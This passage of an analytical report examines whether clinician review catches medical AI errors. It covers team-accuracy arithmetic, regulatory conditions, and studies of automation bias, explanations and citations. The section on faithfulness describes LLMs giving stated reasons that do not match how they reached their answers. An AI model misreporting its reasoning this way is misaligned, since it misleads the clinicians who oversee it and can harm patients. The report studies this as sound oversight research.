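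Some hospitals no longer let staff decide whether an alert deserves a response. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, summarises a study of software that calls the hospital's emergency team automatically. Clinicians still examined the patient, but nobody could dismiss the alert beforehand. The change was associated with fewer deaths and more call-outs, although a study of this kind can't rule out other causes.

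### When review beats the AI alone

A reviewer improves on the software when she corrects more errors than she introduces. This depends on the AI's accuracy, *a*, her catch rate, *c*, and her false override rate, *r*, which is the share of correct outputs that she replaces with a wrong decision. The accuracy of the clinician and the AI together is:

team accuracy = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)c

The accuracy of a clinician and an AI working together is the share of cases in which she leaves a correct output alone plus the share in which she corrects a wrong one. Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time, and the clinician catches half of its errors but wrongly overrides 5% of its correct outputs. In 1,000 cases, the AI gets 950 right and 50 wrong. On average, she corrects 25 of the errors and overrides 47.5 of the correct outputs. The team is right in 92.75% of cases, compared with 95% for the AI alone.

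Her review raises accuracy only if (1 − a)c is greater than a·r. Put another way, the ratio of her catch rate to her false override rate must be above a/(1 − a):

| AI accuracy | Ratio c/r needed to match the AI | Highest false override rate she can afford if she catches half the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 12.5% |
| 90% | 9 | 5.6% |
| 95% | 19 | 2.6% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.5% |

The clinician in the example has a ratio of 10, meaning she is ten times as likely to override the AI when it is wrong as when it is right. At that ratio, her review would improve accuracy if the AI is right 90% of the time but reduce it if the AI is right 95% of the time. If the AI is right 99% of the time, a clinician who overrides 5% of its correct answers would lower accuracy even if she caught every error.

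Clinicians may also catch a smaller share of errors as the software improves. AHRQ warns that they may become less vigilant when a system rarely errs, and so miss the few errors it makes. *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter, 2024) also argues against relying heavily on clinicians' watchfulness.

The formula doesn't show that hospitals should remove the clinician. A clinician who is right 90% of the time on her own still reaches 92.75% with the AI's help, and a hospital may have no legal way to let the AI act alone. Gaube and colleagues call it "synergy" when people and AI do better together than either does alone, and treat it as the most demanding standard for oversight.

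Review can also protect patients if the software performs worse than its developer promised. If the AI is right only 80% of the time at a particular hospital, a clinician with the same catch rate and false override rate raises accuracy to 86%. A hospital that hasn't measured the software on its own patients therefore has a better case for review than one that has confirmed 95% accuracy.

### Mistakes in common

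It is tempting to calculate the risk that an error gets past both the AI and the clinician by multiplying their error rates. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases and the clinician, working alone, in 10%, the product is 0.5%, or five cases in 1,000. This is correct only if the two kinds of error are independent, and they rarely will be, because some cases are hard for everybody. In this hypothetical example, 100 of the 1,000 cases are difficult:

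| | Cases | AI wrong | Clinician wrong alone | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 900 | 10 | 50 | 0.6 |
| Difficult | 100 | 40 | 50 | 20 |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 100 | 20.6 |

The overall error rates are still 5% and 10%, but the AI and the clinician are both wrong in about 21 cases instead of five. Multiplying the rates suggests a catch rate of 90%, when the real figure is about 59%. It would be lower still if the AI's answer influenced her, since the table assumes she decides every case as she would alone.

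The software and the clinician may also make the same mistake because they rely on the same information. If the record doesn't mention a patient's allergy, neither the software nor a doctor who reads only the record can take it into account. Epic's original sepsis model had an unusual form of this problem because its inputs included antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the Michigan study, told Malcom that Epic had in effect trained the model to predict sepsis at the moment when clinicians recognised it, although "we know that clinicians miss sepsis". Such a model tends to give its highest risk scores to patients whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis.

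Researchers can also miss such shared errors. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that they counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered both a culture and antibiotics. If the software and the staff both missed a case and nobody treated it, the patient was counted as not having sepsis.

A manufacturer can run a reader study to measure how often reviewers and the AI make the same mistakes. It could also look for reviewers who are likely to make different mistakes from the AI, such as a doctor who has examined the patient.

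### Errors that do unequal harm

The formula for team accuracy counts every error equally, though a missed cancer is usually far worse than an unnecessary scan. Multiplying (1 − a)c by the average harm a correction prevents, and a·r by the average harm a false override causes, accounts for this difference. In the example with 1,000 cases, the clinician corrected 25 errors and introduced 47.5. If each correction found a missed cancer and each false override led to one unnecessary scan, her review would be well worth having, even though it lowered accuracy.

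A clinician's review of sepsis alerts can make more decisions correct and still increase harm. Suppose 20 of 100 alerts are true, and a nurse dismisses 60 of the 80 false ones along with 4 of the true ones. She is right in 76 cases, while treating every alert as true would be right in 20. But if delaying treatment for one patient with sepsis does as much harm as 20 unnecessary sets of tests, her four mistakes do as much harm as 80 sets, and her correct dismissals avoided only 60. The comparison should also include the harm to other patients when staff spend hours on false alarms, though this is harder to estimate.

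### Which conditions the rules cover

The American and European rules address some of the seven conditions and rely on others being met. In the table below, "requires" means a binding duty or legal condition. "Mentions" means guidance, a product's labelling, or a rule that relates to the condition but does not ensure it is met. The European duties do not yet apply to medical devices.

The EU is stricter about authority and competence, while the American exemption focuses more on the evidence behind a recommendation. None of the four sets a minimum review time or generally requires clinicians to reach their own view before seeing the AI's answer. They also don't require anyone to measure the catch rate or the false override rate.

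| Condition | Criterion 4 and FDA guidance | FDA device authorisation | AI Act, Article 14 (developer) | AI Act, Article 26 (hospital) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Mentions: assumes enough time and excludes urgent uses | Not addressed | Not addressed | Mentions "necessary support" |
| Access to the evidence | Requires that the developer intend it | Mentions: some labelling tells users to view the original images | Not addressed | Not addressed |
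| A basis she can understand | Requires that the developer intend it | Mentions: labelling describes the device and its limits | Requires that she can interpret the output | Not addressed |
| A judgement the AI hasn't shaped | Mentions automation bias | Mentions: some labelling says the device does not replace her own review | Mentions automation bias | Not addressed |
| Skill to do the task unaided | Mentions: assumes enough training | Mentions: labelling names the intended users | Mentions knowledge of the system, not clinical skill | Requires competence and training |
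| Authority to disagree at tolerable cost | Mentions her final judgement, not the cost | Not addressed | Requires a way to override, whatever the cost to her | Requires authority, whatever the cost to her |
| Feedback on errors | Not addressed | Not addressed | Mentions noticing malfunctions | Mentions: the hospital must monitor the system, but need not tell clinicians how their cases turned out |

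## What clinicians do when the AI is wrong

Researchers have measured how often clinicians correct an AI's mistakes, though the rules don't require such measurements. Some planted errors in the AI's output, while others chose cases that a real product had got wrong.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. A supposed AI system suggested a grade for each. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

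| Radiologists | Correct grades when the AI was right | Correct grades when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column shows the catch rate, which is the share of the AI's errors that radiologists corrected. Even the very experienced radiologists corrected fewer than half, and each of the three groups gave a wrong grade to about a fifth of the mammograms that the AI had graded correctly. By the formula for team accuracy, inexperienced radiologists were right about 62% of the time, but would have been right 70% of the time if they had accepted every AI suggestion. Very experienced radiologists were about one percentage point more accurate than the AI.

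Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow AI suggestions that overstated how suspicious a mammogram was. In a clinic, that kind of mistake leads to needless tests.

The researchers did not compare these results with radiologists' performance without AI, a large gap that they acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging. The radiologists might have given some of the wrong grades anyway. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, also warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated and its error rate was so high.

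### A trial of doctors using ChatGPT

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan from June to August 2025 (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on LLMs, which covered how to evaluate a model's answers critically.

Doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's suggestions, the usual sources, or neither. Half of the doctors received the model's suggestions unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases. According to the protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, the errors were subtle but clinically significant, and a trained doctor should have been able to spot them.

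Three physicians marked the answers without knowing each participant's group. They gave credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. Doctors with error-free suggestions averaged 84.9%, and doctors with flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free suggestions and 76.1% with flawed ones.

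These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the doctors offered flawed suggestions scored about 28 points lower on the cases with errors. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of each group chose to consult ChatGPT, so the effect on doctors who read a wrong suggestion may have been larger.

The trial can't show whether the course helped, because everyone had taken it. But 20 hours is probably more training than most hospitals would offer to comply with the EU's AI Act, and errors still got through. The trial was small and used a model that is now old. In a later study with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, the same team tested ways of prompting doctors to be more careful (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*).

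### Automation bias or plain misinformation

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the trial shows the effect of wrong information in general. A doctor who reads a plausible mistake in a textbook, or hears one from a colleague, will probably also do worse. To call the effect automation bias, researchers would have to show that doctors relied on a mistake because it came from a machine.

The trial also had no group that worked without suggestions. If doctors working alone would have scored 80%, then correct suggestions raised the score by about five points and flawed ones lowered it by about seven, so a good part of the gap would come from the benefit of correct suggestions.

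A better comparison would give doctors the same wrong text, tell some that an AI wrote it and others that a specialist did, and include a group with no advice. If doctors followed the text equally often under both labels, the objection would be right. If they followed it more often under the AI label, the extra deference would be automation bias. The study would also need correct advice under both labels, in case doctors simply trust one source more.

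*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes a similar, earlier experiment by Gaube and others. People wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made the participants less accurate regardless of its label.

In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) found some signs of the opposite of automation bias. Four radiologists in France reviewed mammograms from 220 women after a first reader, either a commercial AI product or one of five other radiologists, had marked anything suspicious. The marks all looked alike, and the researchers randomly decided whether to tell the reviewer if the AI or a radiologist had made them.

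Allowing for whether the first reading was correct, the reviewers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision if it came from the AI. They also corrected more of the AI's errors when they knew an AI had made them (in 19.1% of cases, compared with 13.6%). So these radiologists seem to have been more suspicious of AI than of their colleagues. They had good reason to be, since the researchers had given them a summary of the product's performance and common failures. The AI's errors may also have been easier to see. Reviewers dismissed 63% of its false marks on large calcium deposits, but only 21% of those on benign masses. (At least one of the authors works for Hera-MI, which makes the software.)

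Although the reviewers were suspicious of the AI, their final decisions were right less often after an AI first reading (80.8%) than after a human one (85.0%), because the AI had marked so much healthy tissue. The reviewers also dismissed 13 correct AI marks on cancers but none of the radiologists' correct marks. The first reader, whether AI or human, missed a cancer 52 times, and the reviewer found it in 20 of those cases.

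The objection is at least partly right, but it doesn't make clinician review any safer. An error reaches the patient whether the doctor believed it because a machine produced it or because it sounded plausible. Her reason for believing it matters more for the remedy. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, overseers are meant to be aware of automation bias, but that awareness may not help a doctor much if she would have believed the same sentence in a textbook.

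### Outcomes that contradict the AI

The doctors in Pakistan had no results that could show them a suggestion was wrong. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments, with 223 participants recruited online, in which doctors did have such results.

Each doctor saw 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The classification was worthless, because patients in both groups responded to the drug in the same way. At the end, the doctors scored the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

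| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 105 | 118 |
| Patients who recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Patients who recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients whom doctors treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients whom doctors treated | 56% | 37% |
| Correct score for the drug in both groups | 50 | 0 |
| Doctors' average score for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
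| Doctors' average score for "less sensitive" patients | 51 | 47.2 |

In the first experiment, the average doctor withheld a useful drug from about 13 of the 30 patients labeled "less sensitive". The drug raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, so withholding it kept six or seven of those patients from recovering. In the second experiment, the drug had no effect, but the doctors thought it worked, especially in the patients the AI had recommended it for.

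A doctor who follows the label sees less of the evidence against it, which is part of the difficulty. In the first experiment, such a doctor gave the drug to about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, so she saw only about three go untreated. This excuse is weaker in the second experiment, where she left about 19 of the "less sensitive" patients untreated and around 13 of them recovered anyway.

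Vinas and colleagues accept that the doctors may have been deferring reasonably under uncertainty rather than showing a bias. The doctors knew nothing about the disease, nobody had told them whether the AI was reliable, and medical training teaches doctors to follow an established classification unless they have a strong reason not to. This is a fair defence of their decisions to treat, but a weaker one of their final scores, because the recovery rates contained everything they needed to score the drug correctly.

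There are other reasons for caution. The participants reported their own profession, and a real doctor would know far more about each patient than a label. The researchers also didn't test the same classification from a human source. They had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public without presenting the classification as an AI's, so this too may be an effect of wrong information in general.

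Still, these doctors received immediate and accurate feedback on every patient, which is much more than most clinicians get. If that wasn't enough to expose a worthless classification, a hospital can't assume that its staff will notice one from experience.

### Errors made by real products

Some researchers have tested clinicians using mistakes made by products already on sale. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) also included unaided readings, which the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues lacked. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI, then read them again six weeks later with software from the company Lunit. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the software missed and 14 healthy cases in which it marked something.

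On the 14 cancers that the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the software to 39% with it. A typical reader found about ten of these cancers alone and five or six with the software. These are errors of omission on cancers that experienced readers had shown they could find.

The software's false alarms did no such damage. On healthy cases that it had marked, the readers' specificity rose from 21% unaided to 39% with the software. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one of these cases, a normal mammogram that six of the ten readers wrongly marked when working alone. Only two did so with the software, although it displayed three marks. Those marks came with suspicion scores of at most 35 out of 100, which may have reassured the readers. The unaided specificity of 21% also shows how hard these cases were.

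Cameras tracked the readers' eyes. On the missed cancers, readers fixed their gaze slightly less often with the software than without it, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. Such a small change alongside such a large fall in sensitivity suggests that some readers may have looked at the cancer and decided it was nothing. But this was a pilot study, and AuntMinnie reports that the researchers urged care in interpreting it.

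The harm extends beyond mammograms. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested 259 clinicians on treatment decisions for patients with breathing failure. The clinicians made the right decision 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw a model's wrong predictions.

Clinicians can still be more accurate with AI overall. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, both with and without an authorised AI product, and their average accuracy was higher with it. The researchers hadn't filled the test with cases the product got wrong.

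In the radiography study *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's output and could then change their answer. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. At those rates, the AI would improve average accuracy as long as it was wrong in fewer than about three quarters of cases. Students lost twice as much when the AI was wrong, 9.6 points, and gained no more than the other participants when it was right.

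### Experience, time pressure and the task

Experience helps in most of these studies, but how much it helps varies widely. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, found the clearest difference by experience. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans, with and without software that a Munich practice uses routinely. The software had marked a harmless vessel in half of the scans.

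Three inexperienced readers rated 63% of those vessels as certainly normal without the software, but only 23% with it. They also recommended a follow-up MRI for 21 of the 30 readings with the software, compared with nine without it. Three board-certified neuroradiologists rated 63% as certainly normal both with and without the software. It is encouraging that their ratings didn't change, but this result comes from three people and 30 readings.

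The inexperienced readers also gained the most. Their sensitivity for real aneurysms rose from 69% to 100%. A hospital might accept some extra MRI scans for that gain, but the study included no cases where the software missed an aneurysm, so it could not measure what happens then. Many of the readers assumed that the software's makers had tuned it to miss very little, and they weren't much worried about aneurysms it had failed to mark. Given the NHS study's results for missed cancers, they seem to have worried too little.

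Two of the radiologists said they would feel obliged to follow up a mark for legal reasons even if they doubted it. This agrees with the experiments on mock jurors, so some apparent automation bias may be self-protection.

Experience made less difference in a study by Pesapane and others, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive*. When radiologists saw a manipulated AI result before reading the scan, the least experienced followed it 41.7% of the time and the most experienced 30.0%. Reading the scan first gave little protection. Overall, radiologists followed the wrong result in 36.1% of cases if they saw it first, and changed a correct reading to match it in 33.9% if they saw it afterwards. Other researchers have found that order matters more. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, physicians deferred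 noticeably more to an LLM when they saw its suggestion before making their own judgement.

The evidence on time pressure is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. They had limited time for half of the images. AI made them more accurate overall, but in about 7% of assessments, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong estimate. These errors were no more frequent under time pressure, but they were larger.

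The 7% figure is not comparable to the results for mammograms, although it looks much better. Dratsch and colleagues counted what happened when the AI was wrong, while the 7% is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right. Suppose the AI was wrong in 15 of 100 assessments, and the expert had answered ten of those correctly on her own. If she then changed seven correct answers to match the AI, she gave up a correct answer in seven of those ten cases.

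A pathologist who is estimating a percentage, rather than choosing a diagnosis, can also compromise with the AI. Rosbach and colleagues calculated that the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence on the final answer as the expert's own. An expert who first thought 40%, then saw the AI's 60%, would tend to settle just below 50%. This is a sensible way to use advice that is about as accurate as one's own judgment, and it limits both the damage from a wrong estimate and the benefit from a correct one. The AI's relative influence grew under time pressure.

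Time pressure doesn't always make the effects of AI errors worse. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes another pathology study, in which experts held more firmly to their own mistakes when the AI happened to make the same ones. Time pressure weakened that effect.

These results only partly support the FDA's claim that automation bias gets worse in urgent situations. They also show that removing the urgency is not enough to prevent it, because the doctors in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes for each case, longer than many real appointments, and the planted errors still lowered their scores. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automation bias appears to vary in size with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result, so a catch rate from one product may not apply to another.

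### From test cases to practice

In these experiments the AI is wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. It was wrong in 30% of the test mammograms that Dratsch and colleagues used, in half of the cases for one group of doctors in Pakistan, and in nearly half of the NHS mammograms. Researchers have little choice, because real errors are rare. In the earlier screening example, the software missed one cancer in every 1,000 scans, so a study of how radiologists respond to 100 such misses would need about 100,000 scans and a wait of a year or more to learn which women had cancer.

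If clinicians become less vigilant when a system rarely errs, as AHRQ warns, they may catch a smaller share of errors in practice than in the experiments. When a disease is rare, clinicians can instead come to trust the system too little. Kim and colleagues point out that only about 2% of people have a brain aneurysm, so even accurate software will raise more false alarms than true ones. Radiologists would get used to dismissing its marks and would sometimes dismiss correct ones.

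Other features of practice should make errors easier to catch than in a written case. A doctor with a real patient can get information that a written case leaves out, by asking another question, repeating a test or checking on the patient the next day. If the treatment is wrong, the patient may fail to improve, and the doctor can reconsider. The doctor is also responsible for the patient, unlike someone reviewing an imaginary case. These advantages are largest for doctors at the bedside and much smaller for radiologists, who often have little more than the images in practice too.

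Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than real ones. A researcher can put a subtle mistake in an easy case, but a real product tends to fail on cases that are difficult for everyone.

There is less evidence from real clinical use, and not all of it suggests that clinicians trust AI too much. ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish breast screening trial, replaced one of two radiologists with AI and sent disagreements to a consensus discussion. According to Sossavi and colleagues, the radiologists in those discussions gave less weight to findings flagged by the AI than to those flagged by a colleague. This protects women from some false alarms, but a cancer that only the AI has found may get too little attention. A cancer that neither the radiologist nor the AI flags is not discussed at all, because only disagreements are sent to discussion.

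## Whether explanations let clinicians detect errors

In many of these experiments, clinicians saw a grade, a mark or a prediction with little explanation. Criterion 4 relies on clinicians being able to judge a recommendation when they can see its basis. Their ability to do so depends on what the developer shows them, because at least four different kinds of information are treated as a basis.

### Four kinds of basis

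Suppose software recommends a half dose of apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots, for an 82-year-old woman with an irregular heartbeat. Under the drug's US labelling, such patients should get a half dose if they meet at least two of three criteria: an age of at least 80, a weight of 60 kilograms or less, and a blood test that suggests weak kidneys. Her record lists her weight as 58 kilograms, but that entry is three years old and she now weighs 67. Her kidneys are healthy, so she meets only the age criterion and should get the full dose. A half dose would protect her less well against a stroke.

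One kind of basis is a guideline or other rule matched to the patient's facts, as in the FDA's example of software for kidney failure. The doctor would see the three criteria beside "82 years" and "58 kilograms". She can weigh the patient and check the rule without relying on the software. The FDA also suggests giving the guideline's date or version, which could expose an outdated rule. This kind of basis can reveal a wrong fact or a misapplied criterion, but not something that nobody recorded or a better guideline that the software didn't use.

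A summary of the training data and validation studies is the same for every patient. It might report that the software chose the right dose for 95% of 20,000 people. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, recommends asking of any AI study, "Were patients like mine studied?" A clinician who asks this could learn that the developer tested the software only on younger adults, but not that this woman's weight is out of date.

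A heat map colours the parts of an image that most influenced the output, and a list of influential inputs shows which facts in a record did. In this case, the list might put weight first, which could prompt the doctor to check it. Such lists can also show that a model relies on something it shouldn't. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that treated a priest's visit as a strong sign that the patient would soon die. A doctor who saw this could discount the prediction for a patient who had only asked for communion. But if the model produces a wrong output from the right part of the image or record, the map or list will look normal.

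The last kind is an LLM's written rationale with citations. For example, the rationale might be that the patient is elderly and light, so a full dose could cause bleeding, with a link to the drug's labelling. The doctor can catch an invented source or a false statement about the patient by checking the citation and the patient's record, but she won't find evidence the model left out unless she looks for it herself.

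### Heat maps from a biased model

The best-known test of image explanations, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), used a model that the researchers had deliberately made unreliable. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

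The clinicians judged two cases without AI, with 73.0% accuracy. They then judged six cases with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one. About half also saw images showing which areas had influenced the model.

| Model | Change in accuracy without explanations (95% confidence interval) | Change in accuracy with explanations (95% confidence interval) |
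|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 points (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 points (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 points (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The explanations reduced the loss of accuracy caused by the biased model by 2.3 points (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), a difference that could be due to chance. A modest benefit is possible, but even at the top of that range, clinicians using the biased model with explanations would have been about four points less accurate than clinicians working alone.

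According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the images meant to explain the AI's output highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians missed this, possibly because the ribs lie over the lungs on a chest X-ray, so a highlighted rib can look like a highlighted patch of lung.

Software that analyses images can't be exempt, so a heat map on an X-ray will never be the basis that Criterion 4 requires. The trial is more relevant to authorised imaging devices, whose makers may offer heat maps as a safeguard against errors.

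### What an explanation adds to the answer

A later study used explanations that were closer to the way a clinician might justify an estimate. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and a junior obstetrician to estimate the age of fetuses from 65 ultrasound images. The participants worked first alone, then with a model's estimate, and then with the estimate and an explanation, which showed parts of similar images from the model's training.

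Seeing the model's estimate cut participants' average error in estimating fetal age from 23.5 days to 15.7. Adding explanations cut it to 14.3, but that further change could easily be chance, and some participants did worse with the explanations. Neither participants' age nor their experience predicted who would benefit. The explanations also made participants slightly more confident, but not significantly better at relying on the model only when it was more accurate than they were. The study was small, and clinicians don't normally estimate fetal age by eye, so they had more reason than usual to defer to the model.

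Specialists doing more familiar work showed a similar pattern. In a study of 35 neurosurgeons described in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, the neurosurgeons' accuracy on brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI's prediction. Adding a heat map raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement.

Other studies are more favourable. A 2026 review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, identified 13 studies of whether explainable AI improved performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found harm. In two studies, explanations of incorrect advice lowered clinicians' trust in the AI or their understanding of it. Lower trust is appropriate when the advice is wrong. Another review, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, describes an experiment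 in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones.

Some of the disagreement may come from which errors researchers chose to test. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, radiologists judged how far a cancer had spread, and one type of explanation let them check individual tumours but not how the software had combined these into a stage. That explanation would have looked good in a study that planted errors in the software's tumour findings, but useless in one that planted errors in the staging.

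Confidence scores, shown as numbers or coloured warnings, are a simpler aid. They do give information about the individual case, and a score of 55% could persuade a doctor to look again. But a score can only reflect the information the model has. The apixaban software might be 98% confident in the half dose because that dose would be right for a woman of 58 kilograms. A high score on a wrong answer could then discourage the doctor from weighing her.

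### Written reasons from a language model

An LLM can give its reasons in ordinary sentences, which are easier to read than a heat map. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested several ways of presenting these reasons. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases with scans. One group worked without an LLM, and three saw different outputs from GPT-4, including its mistakes.

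| What the radiologists saw | Accuracy of the LLM alone | Gain over radiologists without an LLM | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (could be chance) | 25% to 31% |
| A ranked list of five diagnoses, with short reasons | 65% for the first choice | 2.5 points (could be chance) | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

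(The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation was correct.)

Step-by-step reasoning gave the best results, and Spitzer and colleagues conclude that it helps doctors find and correct errors. The last column only partly supports this. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses far less often than those who saw a list, but about as often as those who saw hardly any explanation. Their gain over this last group seems to have come more from accepting correct diagnoses than from catching wrong ones.

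The LLM was also right more often when it reasoned step by step. An analysis that adjusted for this difference in accuracy still favoured the reasoning. The reasoning had no significant advantage when the researchers looked only at cases in which all three versions were right or all three were wrong, but this restriction excluded the cases where the LLM's help made the most difference.

The result for ranked lists is awkward for the FDA, which has long accepted them as support for a clinician's judgement. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses can look complete and discourage a doctor from thinking of a sixth. However, the list version made mistakes in more of the cases, and those mistakes may have been harder to spot.

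### When the citation looks right

Citations should help doctors review an answer more than the model's reasoning alone, because doctors can compare the answer with a source that the model did not write. Chanda, Wies and colleagues built CORA, a system that answers questions about skin disease from guidelines and a textbook (*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 2026). First, 46 physicians each answered 16 questions alone. They then saw CORA's answers with the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported the answer, and could change their own answers.

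The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. When most of the physicians who rated a question thought that at least one passage supported CORA's answer, the answer was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% for the other questions.

In 48 decisions, the physician's initial answer was right and CORA's was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the passages supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

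The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. A physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have read the passages more generously, in which case the citation did not change her mind. The study also had no group that saw the answers without citations. But the physicians had the relevant sentences highlighted and an explicit instruction to judge the passages, which is more help than a doctor usually gets in a clinic.

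A cited passage can be genuine and on the right subject without justifying the answer. An LLM might recommend methotrexate for a pregnant woman with severe psoriasis and cite a guideline that recommends it for adults with severe psoriasis. But methotrexate can seriously harm a fetus. To catch the error, the doctor has to notice that the passage doesn't address pregnancy.

*AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Umerenkov and others in which LLM explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

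### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Suppose an earlier doctor wrote "possible heart failure" in a patient's notes, and an LLM repeats this as its diagnosis but cites the patient's swollen ankles as the reason. Her current doctor confirms that her ankles are swollen and thinks that two separate assessments agree, when the model has only copied the earlier doctor's guess.

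LLM explanations may not faithfully reflect the model's reasoning. Spitzer and colleagues cite research that found explanations did not match the model's decision and so were of little help in checking its reasoning. In their own experiment, GPT-4 sometimes gave a correct diagnosis with an incorrect explanation. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning accepted 94.0% of those diagnoses, compared with 90.8% when the explanation was also correct. If they had been judging each diagnosis by its explanation, they should have rejected more of those with incorrect explanations.

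CORA was instructed to answer only from the passages it had retrieved and to list those it used. But Chanda and colleagues report that physicians thought only 60.6% of the listed passages supported the answer. The list was therefore a poor guide to the evidence for CORA's answer, although CORA may still have used the other passages.

Heat maps have the same problem. Nicolson and colleagues cite research showing that many methods produce maps that don't depend on the underlying model, so a clinician could be looking at a map that would be much the same if the model had learned something else.

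An unfaithful rationale, which doesn't give the true cause of the AI's answer, can still be useful because the doctor can verify the facts and guidelines it cites. Faithfulness matters when she would object to the true cause, such as a copied guess or the patient's race, and written rationales can't be relied on to reveal such causes.

### Validation instead of explanation

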